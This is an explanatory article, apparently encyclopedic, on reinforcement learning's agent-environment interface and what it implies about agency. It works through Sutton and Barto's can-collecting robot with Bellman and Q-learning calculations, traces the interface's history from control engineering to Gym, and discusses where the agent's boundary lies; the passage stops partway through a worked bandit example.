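# The agent-environment interface of reinforcement learning as a definition of agency

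## What does reinforcement learning mean by an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions, without being shown the right answers. After acting, the program receives a number that measures how well things went, and over time it shifts toward whatever brings higher numbers. Programs trained this way have learned to play backgammon and Go better than the best human players. Researchers describe all such cases in terms of an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything else. A fixed set of signals passes between them, and this arrangement is called the agent-environment interface.

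Engineers need the agent-environment interface to state a problem. It also works as a definition of agency, because it gives conditions under which something counts as an agent. It is an open question how good that definition is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field is a good candidate for a general science of intelligent agents, but criticizes it for having no agreed mathematical model of an agent. Nearly everyone in the field uses the same standard model of an environment, while there are several proposed models of an agent.

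The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the agent as "the learner and decision maker" and the environment as everything outside the agent.

### One turn of the loop

The textbook's chapter on the interface, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is only the part of the robot's control software that decides, from the battery's charge, what the robot should do next. The robot's arm and battery belong to the environment, along with the office, because the agent cannot change them at will.

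A single turn goes like this. The agent receives the current state, which in this example is one of two words, high or low. It picks an action: search for cans for a while, wait in place for somebody to bring one, or (only if the battery is low) go back to base and recharge. Then the world takes its course. The robot finds cans or it doesn't, and the battery drains or holds. One step later the agent receives a reward and a new state together. The reward is always a single number, here the count of cans collected, or −3 if the battery ran flat and somebody had to rescue the robot. With the new state in hand the agent picks again. The record of the whole exchange looks like this, with S for states, A for actions and R for rewards:

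S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The environment's response to an action is partly random, and the textbook describes it fully with one function, p(s′, r | s, a). This function gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the current state is s and the agent takes action a. For any particular s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′ and r.

The function takes only the current state and action as given, so earlier events can matter only through them. A state for which this holds has the Markov property, and a problem built from such states is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto treat the property as a restriction on the state, not on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the robot's battery runs flat sooner after every recharge, the state "low" is not enough,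 because a low battery behaves differently in its first week than in its third year. Adding the number of past recharges to the state fixes the problem.

Often an agent cannot access the full state and receives only a partial observation of it. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from this more general case, in which the agent keeps an internal state and updates it with each observation. The MDP is the simplified case in which the observation reveals the full state.

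Sutton and Barto leave the robot's probabilities as letters. Here is the full dynamics function with numbers filled in, on the assumption that searching always finds two cans and waiting always brings one:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 2 | 0.8 |
| high | search | low | 2 | 0.2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 2 | 0.6 |
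| low | search | high | −3 | 0.4 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 | 1 |

The fifth row is the rescue. The robot's battery dies, it collects nothing, and the rescuers charge it back up to high.

### Policy, return and value

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). It can be very short. A careful policy for the robot is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, while a reckless policy is to always search.

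Comparing the two takes some measure of how things go over time, and the measure is the return, the sum of the rewards that come after the present step t:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a can that arrives one step later than another counts for 0.9 as much, and one that arrives two steps later counts for 0.81 as much. If the careful robot's first four rewards are 2, 2, 0 and 2 (the zero is a trip to the charger), they add 2 + 1.8 + 0 + 1.458 = 5.258 to its return. Discounting also keeps the return finite for a robot that never stops working, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Without discounting, that robot's return would be infinite, and comparing two infinite returns doesn't help in choosing between policies. Tasks that end, such as a game of chess, don't need discounting.

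Returns depend on luck, so the comparison uses their expected value. The value of a state under a policy, v(s), is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy from then on. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and values therefore obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

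The first sum averages over the actions the policy might take, and the second over the next states and rewards that might follow. The quantity averaged is the reward plus the discounted value of the robot's next state.

For the careful policy, with γ = 0.9, this gives two equations:

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

Putting the second into the first gives v(high) = 2 + 0.882 v(high), so v(high) is about 16.95 and v(low) about 15.25.

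For the reckless policy the first equation is the same. The second becomes:

v(low) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) + 0.9 × [0.4 v(high) + 0.6 v(low)]

The two reward terms cancel, so searching on a low battery has an expected immediate reward of zero, the same as recharging. Solving the two equations gives v(high) ≈ 14.38 and v(low) = 11.25. The careful policy is better from either state. The policies differ in value only because of where each action leaves the robot. Recharging always leads back to a full battery, while searching does so four times in ten.

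With these numbers no policy beats the careful one, but that depends on γ. Below about 0.56 the best action on a low battery is to wait, because going to the charger gives up a can now for a reward that comes only later. A robot whose designer chose γ = 0.5 would do best to stand still on its low battery forever, collecting one can per step. The office, the battery and the cans are the same in both cases. The discount factor is part of the definition of the agent's goal, and a person has to choose it.

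### The definition, and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions and tries to increase a quantity called the expected return. It sends its actions to an environment and receives states (or observations) and rewards in return.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents this as a proposal about all learning of goal-directed behavior, whatever sensors, memory or machinery the learner has, but concedes that it may not usefully represent every such problem. The part about goals is called the reward hypothesis and has many critics. The word "tries" is meant loosely. In a passage that *Three Dogmas* quotes, Sutton and Barto explain that an agent need never reach the maximum, as long as it is always trying to get more reward. A learning robot that still acts recklessly is therefore an agent, though a poor one.

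This definition leaves out much of what people usually associate with agency. An agent does not need a body. In Sutton and Barto's account, it can be one component of a larger system, such as a program that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the robot, which then counts as part of the program's environment. An agent does not need consciousness either. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, but only as an analogy for biological systems, and in the mathematics a reward is just a number. An agent also does not need language, since "high" and "low" could be replaced by 1 and 0, and in another of the textbook's examples the actions are voltages that drive the motors of a robot arm.

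Perhaps most surprisingly, an agent doesn't have to understand its environment. Some agents have a model of the environment, which lets them predict the effects of their actions, but the textbook lists this as optional, and a large family of methods, called model-free, does without it. The careful policy, for example, pairs "low" with "recharge" without representing why a flat battery is bad.

The definition does not name an algorithm either. Most of the methods that Sutton and Barto teach work by estimating values, but they say that one can solve these problems without doing so. Abel and colleagues warn against answering the question "what is an agent?" by pointing to a popular method such as Q-learning, which learns an estimate of how good each action is in each state. Q-learning is one example of the logic an agent might run on, and it is far less general as a model of agents than an MDP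 is as a model of environments.

### Does an agent have to learn?

The phrase "learner and decision maker" describes two roles, and a system can fill one without the other. The careful policy, for example, makes decisions but never learns, and people disagree about whether it is an agent.

Many authors use "agent" to mean the thing that learns. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, writes for readers who use the word for a consumer or a firm, and explains that in reinforcement learning the agent is the learning algorithm itself, or an algorithm working on a person's behalf. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) likewise describes an agent as a concrete instance of a learning algorithm. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes it as the learning entity that acts, with the learning algorithm as one of its parts. In this usage,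 an agent has a policy and revises it.

Much of the formal literature doesn't require an agent to learn. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as any function that assigns probabilities to actions given the history so far, and hold that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy." Russell and Subramanian had defined an agent function in much the same way in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, and kept it separate from the program that implements it. Under these definitions the careful rule is a complete agent from its first day, and so is a rule that always waits. A program that learns is an agent too, since learning is one way for present actions to depend on past experience, so these definitions include everything that counts as an agent when learning is required, along with things that never change.

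Whether an agent is a learner or a policy starts to matter when training stops. Rawat separates a training phase, in which the system updates its parameters, from an execution phase, in which it runs a frozen policy. AlphaGo was in the execution phase when it played the Go champion Lee Sedol. If agents are learners, the system Lee played was only the product of an agent, but if agents are policies, it was as much an agent during the match as before it.

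Sutton and Barto count evolutionary methods among the ways of solving reinforcement learning problems. These methods run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, and vary them. But no individual policy learns during its lifetime, and Sutton and Barto leave the methods out of their textbook partly for that reason.

The phrase "tries to increase" has a plain meaning for a learner, which changes its policy to take an action less often when that action brings low reward. A frozen policy makes no such changes. At most, one can say that an earlier process, whether training or a person solving two equations by hand, chose it for the return it would bring. Anyone who wants to call fixed policies agents and also keep the goal in the definition has to either locate the trying outside the agent or stop requiring that anything tries.

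### Does an agent have to have a reward?

In the textbook, reward comes from the environment because it defines the task, and the agent must not be able to set it at will. Murphy instead has the agent compute its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal that it holds. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) allow only actions and observations across the interface and treat reward as a function of the history that expresses the agent's preferences. They note that this departs from Sutton and Barto. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) stays closer to the textbook and includes a reward in everything the agent perceives. These accounts disagree about where reward comes from, but in each the agent still has something to maximize.

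Some definitions go further and leave out reward. In the 2023 paper on continual learning, Abel, Precup and their coauthors define the agent first and introduce reward several definitions later. They say that reward could be a function inside the agent or a special number within each observation, and that their account does not depend on which. Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook, uses the same order in his lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*. Step one is "agenthood," which means having sensations and actions, and step two adds reward.

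Without reward, or something else that distinguishes the two sides, which side is called the agent is a matter of labeling. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function from histories to actions and an environment as a function from histories to observations. It includes a formal remark that swapping the labels on the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. In the can-collecting example, the office and the battery take in "search," "wait" and "recharge" and give back charge levels. If the charge levels were called actions and the commands observations, the office and the battery would be the agent. The swap fails in the textbook's version because rewards flow in only one direction and only one side has a return to increase.

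## Where did the agent-environment interface come from?

Control engineers were drawing two boxes joined by arrows before reinforcement learning had a name. In a home heating system, for example, the controller decides whether the furnace should run and sends it a control signal. The plant is whatever the signal acts on, in this case the furnace and the air in the house. A sensor measures the air temperature and sends the reading back to the controller. Control diagrams usually have two more arrows, one for the reference, which is the temperature the owner set on the dial, and one for the disturbance, such as cold air from an open window.

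Engineers also used the word "environment," but it covered more than the plant. Powers (1995), in *Defining control*, quotes a 1988 engineering textbook by Phillips and Harbor that defines the plant as "that part of the environment to be controlled."

### Bellman's backward calculation

In the late 1950s engineers began to use the term "optimal control" for the problem of designing a controller to minimize or maximize some measure of a system's behavior over time, such as the fuel it burns. The mathematician Richard Bellman had developed dynamic programming, a general method for solving such problems. In 1957 he also introduced the Markov decision process (MDP), the version of the problem in which time passes in discrete steps and outcomes depend partly on chance.

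The designer needs a complete description of the plant before starting, and the calculation then runs backward from the end. Take the can-collecting robot, with the probabilities from the previous section and no discounting. Suppose it has one step left before somebody switches it off for good. On a high battery it should search, for two cans. On a low battery it should wait, for one can, because searching is worth zero on average. Those two numbers are enough to work out the best actions with two steps left, and so on back:

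| Steps left | Battery high | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search (2) | wait (1) |
| 2 | search (3.8) | wait or recharge (2) |
| 3 | search (5.44) | recharge (3.8) |

The numbers in brackets are expected totals. With three steps left and a low battery, recharging earns nothing now but leaves a full battery with two steps to go, which is worth 3.8. Waiting earns 1 + 2 = 3.

The designer does all of this at a desk, without moving the robot. If the designer counted each can as a cost of −1 and each rescue as a cost of 3, then minimized cost, the table would give the same actions, so cost and reward differ only in sign here.

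The work in dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Dynamic programming also doesn't look much like learning, because it calculates backward in time while a learner has to go forward. Sutton and Barto think this is one reason people took so long to connect the two, but they attribute most of the delay to the subjects belonging to separate disciplines with different goals.

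### Learning by trial and error

The idea of learning from consequences came from the study of animals. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911 that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response when satisfaction follows it, and less likely when discomfort does. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a similar machine that would make random choices when its instructions didn't specify an action, cancel them after a "pain" signal and make them permanent after a "pleasure" signal.

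In 1961 Marvin Minsky, who had built a trial-and-error learning machine for his doctorate, called the main difficulty with this kind of learning the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess, for example, ends in one win or loss after dozens of moves, and the learner has to work out which moves deserve the credit.

Few people worked on reinforcement learning over the next two decades. According to Sutton and Barto, many researchers who thought they were studying it were really studying supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer. One exception was John Andreae in New Zealand, whose system STeLLA learned by trial and error while interacting with its environment. STeLLA had an internal model of the world and later an "internal monologue" for dealing with things it couldn't observe. A 1969 paper by Andreae is the earliest work Sutton and Barto know of that discusses reinforcement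 learning in terms of MDPs, but few people read it at the time.

Ian Witten's work grew out of Andreae's. In 1977 Witten published a method for a controller to learn the values of states in an MDP while running. The paper's title, *An Adaptive Optimal Controller for Discrete-Time Markov Environments*, uses the engineers' word "controller" for the agent alongside the modern word "environment". Sutton and Barto found the paper only in 1981, when they had nearly finished a similar method.

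Sutton and Barto came to the subject through Harry Klopf, who argued in the 1970s that learning research had lost sight of the drive to get something from the environment. In the preface to the first edition of their textbook (1998), they recall joining a project at the University of Massachusetts in 1979 to explore Klopf's theory. The simplest idea they found in it was that of "a learning system that wants something" and adapts its behavior to maximize a special signal from its environment. The reward arrow in today's diagram represents that signal, which began as part of a theory of wanting. Dynamic programming also used numbers for good and bad outcomes, but as part of the designer's calculation.

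### The pole and the cart

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) tested a learning system that had to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart left or right. A 1964 version of the task had a teacher that already knew how to balance the pole. Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers removed the teacher in 1968, and Barto and his coauthors used this harder version, in which the learner receives a single failure signal when the pole falls too far or the cart reaches the end of its track.

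This is Minsky's problem in a pure form, because the push that caused the pole to fall may have come long before the fall. Barto and colleagues used two simple units modeled loosely on neurons. The associative search element chose the pushes. The adaptive critic element learned to predict failure, so the system could judge each push without waiting for the pole to fall.

The judgment is a difference between successive predictions:

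δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's prediction before the push, V(s′) is its prediction afterward, and r is the signal from outside, which is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a push takes the critic's prediction from −0.2 to −0.5. The pole is still up, so r is 0, and δ is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.25. The acting element becomes less likely to push that way in that situation, and the critic lowers its prediction for the earlier situation. Over many falls, the effect of the failure spreads back to the pushes that led to it.

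Earlier systems had also used the difference between successive predictions. Sutton (1988) traces the method to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one position by comparing it with the next, and lists Witten's system among the later examples. The pole-balancing system added a clear division between the learner and the rest of the world. Only a description of the cart and pole, a push, and the failure signal passed between them, while the critic's ongoing feedback stayed inside the learner.

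### Watkins and the unknown MDP

In a 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Chris Watkins joined this kind of learning to Bellman's mathematics. Watkins assumed that the environment is an MDP with fixed probabilities, as Bellman had, but did not give those probabilities to the learner. The method was Q-learning. After each step, it corrects its estimate Q(s, a) of the best return available after action a in state s:

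Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a small number that scales each correction.

Suppose the can-collecting robot estimates that searching on a low battery is worth 14, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9. It tries a search, and the battery dies. The reward is −3, and the rescuers recharge the robot, which values its best action on a full battery at 17. The result is −3 + 0.9 × 17 = 12.3, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 14 to 12.3, which brings it to 13.83. On the next try, the robot finds two cans and still has some charge left. If it values its best action on a low battery at 15, the result is 2 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5, and the estimate goes back up to about 14.

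Bellman's method would have averaged both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Q-learning doesn't need to be given these probabilities because the robot experiences each outcome roughly in proportion to its probability. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the right values, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

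Sutton and Barto credit Watkins's thesis with first fully combining dynamic programming and learning from experience, and most of the field adopted its use of MDPs. Andreae, Witten and Paul Werbos had partly combined the two earlier, and Werbos had been arguing since 1977 for bringing them together.

### From controller to agent

Sutton and Barto's textbook gave the scheme its present vocabulary. A footnote that is nearly identical in both editions explains that the authors write agent, environment and action where engineers write controller, controlled system (or plant) and control signal, because their words are "meaningful to a wider audience." The other rows of this table are the nearest equivalents:

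| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| controller | agent |
| plant, or controlled system | environment |
| control signal | action |
| control law | policy |
| sensor reading | state or observation |
| cost | reward, with the sign reversed |
| reference | no separate signal |
| disturbance | no separate signal |

In the footnote, the two authors don't claim that an agent has anything a controller lacks. On that evidence, they chose "agent" because it was a friendlier word, not because the field had discovered that controllers were agents. The word brought associations that weren't in the mathematics. Friendliness wasn't its only appeal, though, since the idea of a system that wants something had attracted them long before they wrote the footnote.

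The new word also suited a shift in AI. In lecture slides, Sutton describes most AI systems built between 1954 and 1985, apart from robots, as problem solvers and question answerers with no sensations or actions. A typical program found a sequence of steps from a starting position to a goal, but nobody carried the steps out. By 1995 Russell and Norvig had made the intelligent agent the unifying theme of the standard AI textbook.

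Some of the translations change the meaning. The environment includes the sensors and anything else that engineers left out of the "plant". The reference signal has no separate arrow in the agent-environment diagram, so a reinforcement learning thermostat would need a reward that falls as the room gets further from the owner's chosen temperature. If the owner can turn the dial, the setting would also have to be part of the state.

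Cost and reward differ in more than sign. A designer who minimizes a cost has the formula for it, while a learning agent only receives numbers, one at a time, and may never learn the rule that produces them. The two editions of the textbook reflect this difference. The first described an environment by separate transition probabilities and expected rewards. In the second, Sutton and Barto merged them into the single function p(s′, r | s, a), because the expected reward is enough for dynamic programming but a learner has to deal with the particular rewards it gets.

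The interface also became more tightly bound to the MDP. The first edition introduces the agent and environment in a chapter called "The Reinforcement Learning Problem," and four sections later introduces the Markov property as one that a state signal may or may not have. The second edition, from 2018, calls the chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes," and its opening diagram shows the interaction "in a Markov decision process." It also gives the reward hypothesis its name and credits Michael Littman with suggesting it.

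### The interface in code

In reinforcement learning, what the agent observes depends on what it does, so researchers could not compare methods by sharing a file of examples, as they can in supervised learning. They had to share programs that could communicate with each other. Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) trace their attempt at this to RL-Interface, a 1996 project by Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria.

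Its successor, RL-Glue (Tanner and White, 2009), was meant to formalize Sutton and Barto's interface, with observations in place of states. It divided an experiment into four programs. The agent program contains the learning algorithm and chooses actions, and the environment program produces observations and rewards. A third program, which has no counterpart in the textbook's diagram, runs the experiment and measures how well the agent does. The fourth, the glue, passes messages between the others. The programs could be in different languages and communicate over a network.

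RL-Glue specified both the agent and the environment sides of the interface, but *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) specified only the environment, under the heading "Environments, not agents." A Gym environment has two main functions. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and some extra information. Gym has no agent class, so users can write the agent however they like.

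Gym's designers made this choice for convenience, and wanted to allow two styles of agent. In one, the agent receives the observation and reward at every step and learns as it goes. In the other, the agent receives only observations, while a separate algorithm collects the rewards and later uses them to compute an update. The second kind of agent never receives a reward, so it doesn't meet the textbook's definition of an agent, although Gym's example code would still call it `agent`. The object and the algorithm together do meet the definition. Gym's designers didn't need to decide which of the two is the agent, and left that to each user.

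Gym included the old cart and pole as a task called CartPole. Gym's successor, *Gymnasium* (2024), keeps `reset` and `step`, and can also run many copies of an environment in parallel, with one policy acting in all of them.

In Gym, the environment's `step` function returns the reward, in line with the textbook's diagram. Sutton and Barto even wrote in their first edition that a complete specification of an environment defines a task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments, separates the environment from the task, defining the environment as the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. The reward belongs to the task, along with the discount factor, the starting states and the rule for when to stop. One maze can then support several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. This returns to the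 control engineers' practice of putting the goal in a specification that somebody imposes on the system.

### What the control engineers kept

In Gymnasium, only `step` moves the simulation forward, so the pole stays still between calls, however long the agent takes to choose. A section below covers the problems this causes outside a simulator. Control theory still uses continuous time, in which a system changes at every instant and the controller may act at any of them. Its version of Bellman's equation for this case is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which has roots in nineteenth-century physics. Sutton and Barto use only discrete steps for simplicity, but note that many of the ideas extend to continuous time.

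Control engineers also treat delay as a property of the system that a designer must measure and allow for. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, if you keep turning up the heat until the water feels right, the water already in the pipe will be too hot. The loop in the previous section has no term for the time between an action and its effect, or between an event and the agent's observation of it. To represent a delay, a designer has to put it into the state, for example by including the last few turns of the tap.

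The first edition notes that the position and speed of a real cart and the angle and rate of turn of its pole would not be a fully Markov state, because sensors distort and delay their measurements, the pole bends and the bearings warm up. It adds that the learner often does well anyway, and that early systems balanced the pole with a state that recorded the cart's position only as left, middle or right.

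Disturbance is the last of the missing arrows. Control theorists often write the next state as a function of three things:

x′ = f(x, u, w)

In this equation x is the present state, u is the control signal and w is the disturbance. An MDP has no w and includes its effects in the probabilities in p. This loses nothing for a gust of wind that is random in the same way every day, since every finite MDP can be converted to the three-part form and back. But keeping w separate lets an engineer ask how strong a gust the controller can survive, without knowing how likely any gust is. The standard MDP needs those probabilities first, and the policy with the highest expected return may drop the pole in a rare storm.

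## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. "Arbitrarily" means to any value at any time. The can-collecting robot's software can choose "recharge" whenever the battery is low, but it can't make the battery full just by choosing to, so the battery belongs to the environment.

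Sutton and Barto draw the line further in than a person's skin or a robot's casing, where most people would expect it, because they count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as environment. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors are part of its environment, since a motor can stall and a joint can stick. They treat a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs the same way. For example, someone with a cramp can decide to straighten their leg, but the leg may not move as they intend.

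The boundary between agent and environment doesn't depend on what the agent knows. A robot with the full table of probabilities from the first section would know everything about how its battery behaves, but the battery would still run down. Sutton and Barto give the example of a Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still be unable to solve.

### Why the reward is on the outside

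When an animal eats something sweet, its nervous system turns the taste into a signal that works something like a reward. This happens inside the animal's body, yet the textbook treats the reward as external to the agent. Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez later divided the environment into an external part, which surrounds the animal, and an internal part, which is inside the animal and produces the reward. The whole animal is then the agent plus its internal environment. In 2009 Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto proposed that such rewards come from evolution. On their account, a reward function is good if animals that learn from it end up fitter.

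Sutton and Barto put muscles outside the agent because it can't, in fact, fully control them. They also require reward to be outside the agent's control, because reward defines the task. A chess program that could award itself a win at any time would have no reason to play well. Real systems may or may not meet this requirement, and agents that can alter their own reward are discussed in a later section.

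### Four ways to drive a car

Exercise 3.3 in the same chapter asks the reader where to draw the line for a person driving a car, and offers four places:

| Where the line falls | Actions | What the agent needs to observe | What it leaves to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between brain and body | muscle twitches | position of the limbs, the pedals, the road | limbs, car, traffic |
| Between body and car | accelerator, steering wheel, brake | speed, the road | engine, brakes, traffic |
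| Between tire and road | torque on each tire | speed, slope, grip | road surface, traffic |
| Around the whole trip | where to drive | time, fuel, errands | all of the driving |

Each choice of boundary creates a different learning problem. Suppose a drive takes 20 minutes and the only reward comes on arrival. An agent that picks destinations makes one decision, and the reward is clearly due to that decision. An agent that works the pedals ten times a second makes 12,000 decisions before it gets any reward. One that sends muscle commands a hundred times a second makes 120,000, and most random sequences of those commands don't even press a pedal. But the agent that picks destinations cannot respond to a skid.

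Moving the line between agent and environment can also change the goal by accident. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward ten seconds away is 100 pedal decisions away and counts for about 37% of its full weight. The same reward is 1,000 muscle decisions away and counts for about 0.004%. To keep the goal the same, a designer has to raise the discount factor to about 0.999 per muscle decision.

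Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one location for the boundary over another, and they leave the question open. Their control rule doesn't settle it. Read strictly, it rules out tire torque, because the engine may not deliver it, the position of the brake pedal, because the foot may slip, and the movement of the foot, because a cramp may prevent it. But an agent always controls its own choice. If the action is choosing to brake, and everything that follows belongs to the environment, then the second row passes the test, and so do the other three. The textbook's examples of actions range from motor voltages to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

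One practical way to choose the boundary is to compare how well agents learn with different interfaces. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) did this in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, varying the observations and rewards but keeping the actions, simulator and learning algorithm fixed. A language model wrote small programs that set the agent's observations and rewards. The researchers trained a new agent on each of 30 candidates per task, scored it by how often it completed the task, and had the model improve on the better candidates. On the hardest grid puzzle, which has several rooms and a fixed order of subgoals, agents with the best interface succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 1% when the search could change only the reward and agents received the simulator's raw observations. When a robot arm had to follow a moving target, agents succeeded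 45% of the time if the search could change both observations and rewards, but never if it could change only observations. On the easiest puzzle, changing only the observations was enough.

People decided before these experiments what counted as success, so the score came from outside the interface. Researchers can rank interfaces by performance only after someone has decided what the agent is for.

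### Agents inside agents

A single robot can contain several agents, each with its own boundary. Sutton and Barto describe a high-level agent whose decisions form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. In the can-collecting robot, the battery-watching agent might send "search" to a second agent that steers the wheels. The steering agent can't change that command, so the command is part of its environment. The steering agent is also part of the battery-watching agent's environment, because the battery-watching agent can't control how well it steers.

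Both boundaries are correct, and learning by one agent can change the other's environment. Suppose the steering agent learns to take shorter routes, so that a search on a high battery leaves it high nine times in ten instead of eight. The careful policy's value on a high battery rises from 16.95 to about 18.35. The battery and the office are the same as before, but the battery-watching agent's environment has changed because it includes the steering agent inside the same robot.

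The textbook's bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that make a useful chemical, has a similar structure but only one learner. The agent chooses a target temperature, and an ordinary controller turns the heater on and off to reach it. That controller is part of the agent's environment.

### Does the rule find the boundary or assume it?

The control rule refers to "the agent", so applying it to the battery requires already knowing which agent is meant. If it is the battery-watching software, the steering software is outside the agent, and vice versa. The rule gives consistent results either way but doesn't help to choose between them. Sutton and Barto more or less concede this when they write that, in practice, the boundary is fixed once somebody has selected particular states, actions and rewards.

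The rule that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to its environment has strange results when applied to the agent's own parts. Many modern agents are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights by a fixed procedure that responds to experience, so the agent can't set them to whatever it likes, and after training stops it can't change them at all. The rule therefore places the weights outside the agent, but without them nothing is left to choose actions. Memory has the same problem, since a person can't forget an address on purpose or make sure of remembering it.

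The rule is best read as a way to check a boundary somebody has already proposed. A designer can use it to see that the motors don't belong with the decision maker, but not to find the decision maker in a collection of parts. The textbook's looser remarks fit this reading. Sutton and Barto allow actions that only control what the agent thinks about, and states such as being unsure where an object is, so they are willing to put parts of a mind in the environment when the problem calls for it.

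More formal work makes the assumption openly. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) starts with an interface, which consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. Its definition of an agent deliberately ignores the mechanisms that produce behavior, so there is no need to decide whether the weights are inside the agent. But this means we can't use the definition to determine which parts of a physical system are the agent or, given the label swap that Abel and colleagues pointed out, even which side of the interface is the agent.

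Some questions do require knowing which parts are the agent. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) argues that today's reinforcement learning programs deserve a very small but nonzero degree of ethical concern. Anyone who accepts this has to ask what the concern is owed to, and Tomasik notes that it isn't always clear which parts of the code are the agent and which are the environment.

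An agent can find part of a boundary by experiment if somebody first gives it a set of actions. Suppose the can-collecting robot also reads a wall thermometer. The office warms up in the afternoon, when people drink the most soda and the robot does most of its searching. Searching and warmth are therefore correlated in the robot's records, although searching doesn't heat the office. If the robot picks its actions at random for a while, that correlation disappears, but the one between searching and the battery level remains.

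Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) turned this idea into a method in *Discovering What You Can Control*. They define an agent's sphere of influence as the set of observed quantities whose later distribution changes when the agent's action is set from outside, overriding its normal causes. Their program makes 80 runs with an ordinary exploratory policy and 80 with random actions. It then tests whether the typical size of each quantity's changes differs between the two groups, and hides the quantities that show no difference. An ordinary learning algorithm trains on the rest.

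They tried this on simulated bodies, with up to 100 irrelevant readings added to the observations. On the hardest version of a task in which an arm reaches for a target, a learner that received all the observations scored 8. One that used the filter scored 907, close to the 925 of a learner that had the correct list from the start. But on the medium version of a walking task, the learner with the filter scored 792, while the one with the full observations scored 902.

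This experiment finds the limit of the agent's influence, which lies further out than the textbook's limit of absolute control. A robot can influence its battery, for example, but the battery is still outside the agent. The experiment is also a poor guide to what an agent should observe when events beyond its influence matter. A driver needs to see traffic lights, but filtering observations by influence would hide most of them.

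### The same data with the line in two places

In the cases so far, moving the boundary changed the problem, but Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers cases where it changes only the description. Programs that learn Atari games from the screen usually shrink the picture before passing it to a neural network. A researcher could count the shrinking step as part of the agent, so that the environment sends out full-size pictures, or as part of the environment, which then sends out small ones. The program and its moves are the same either way.

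But the theory uses the optimal value function, Q\*, which Q-learning is designed to estimate. If two screens differ only in a detail that shrinking removes, Q\* can give them different values under the first description but must give them the same value under the second. The problem's optimal value function therefore depends on which description is used.

Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a problem that ends after one action, described in two ways. In the first description, two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and the agent's only possible action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B and can only predict 0.5 for both. In the second description, there is one situation, and its reward is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The learner can't distinguish the two descriptions with any amount of data.

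A standard theorem guarantees that the learned policy earns, on average, at least

v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v\* is the best possible average reward, which is 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from having limited data, which we can set to 0. ε_approx is the average squared gap between the true values and the best prediction available to the learner.

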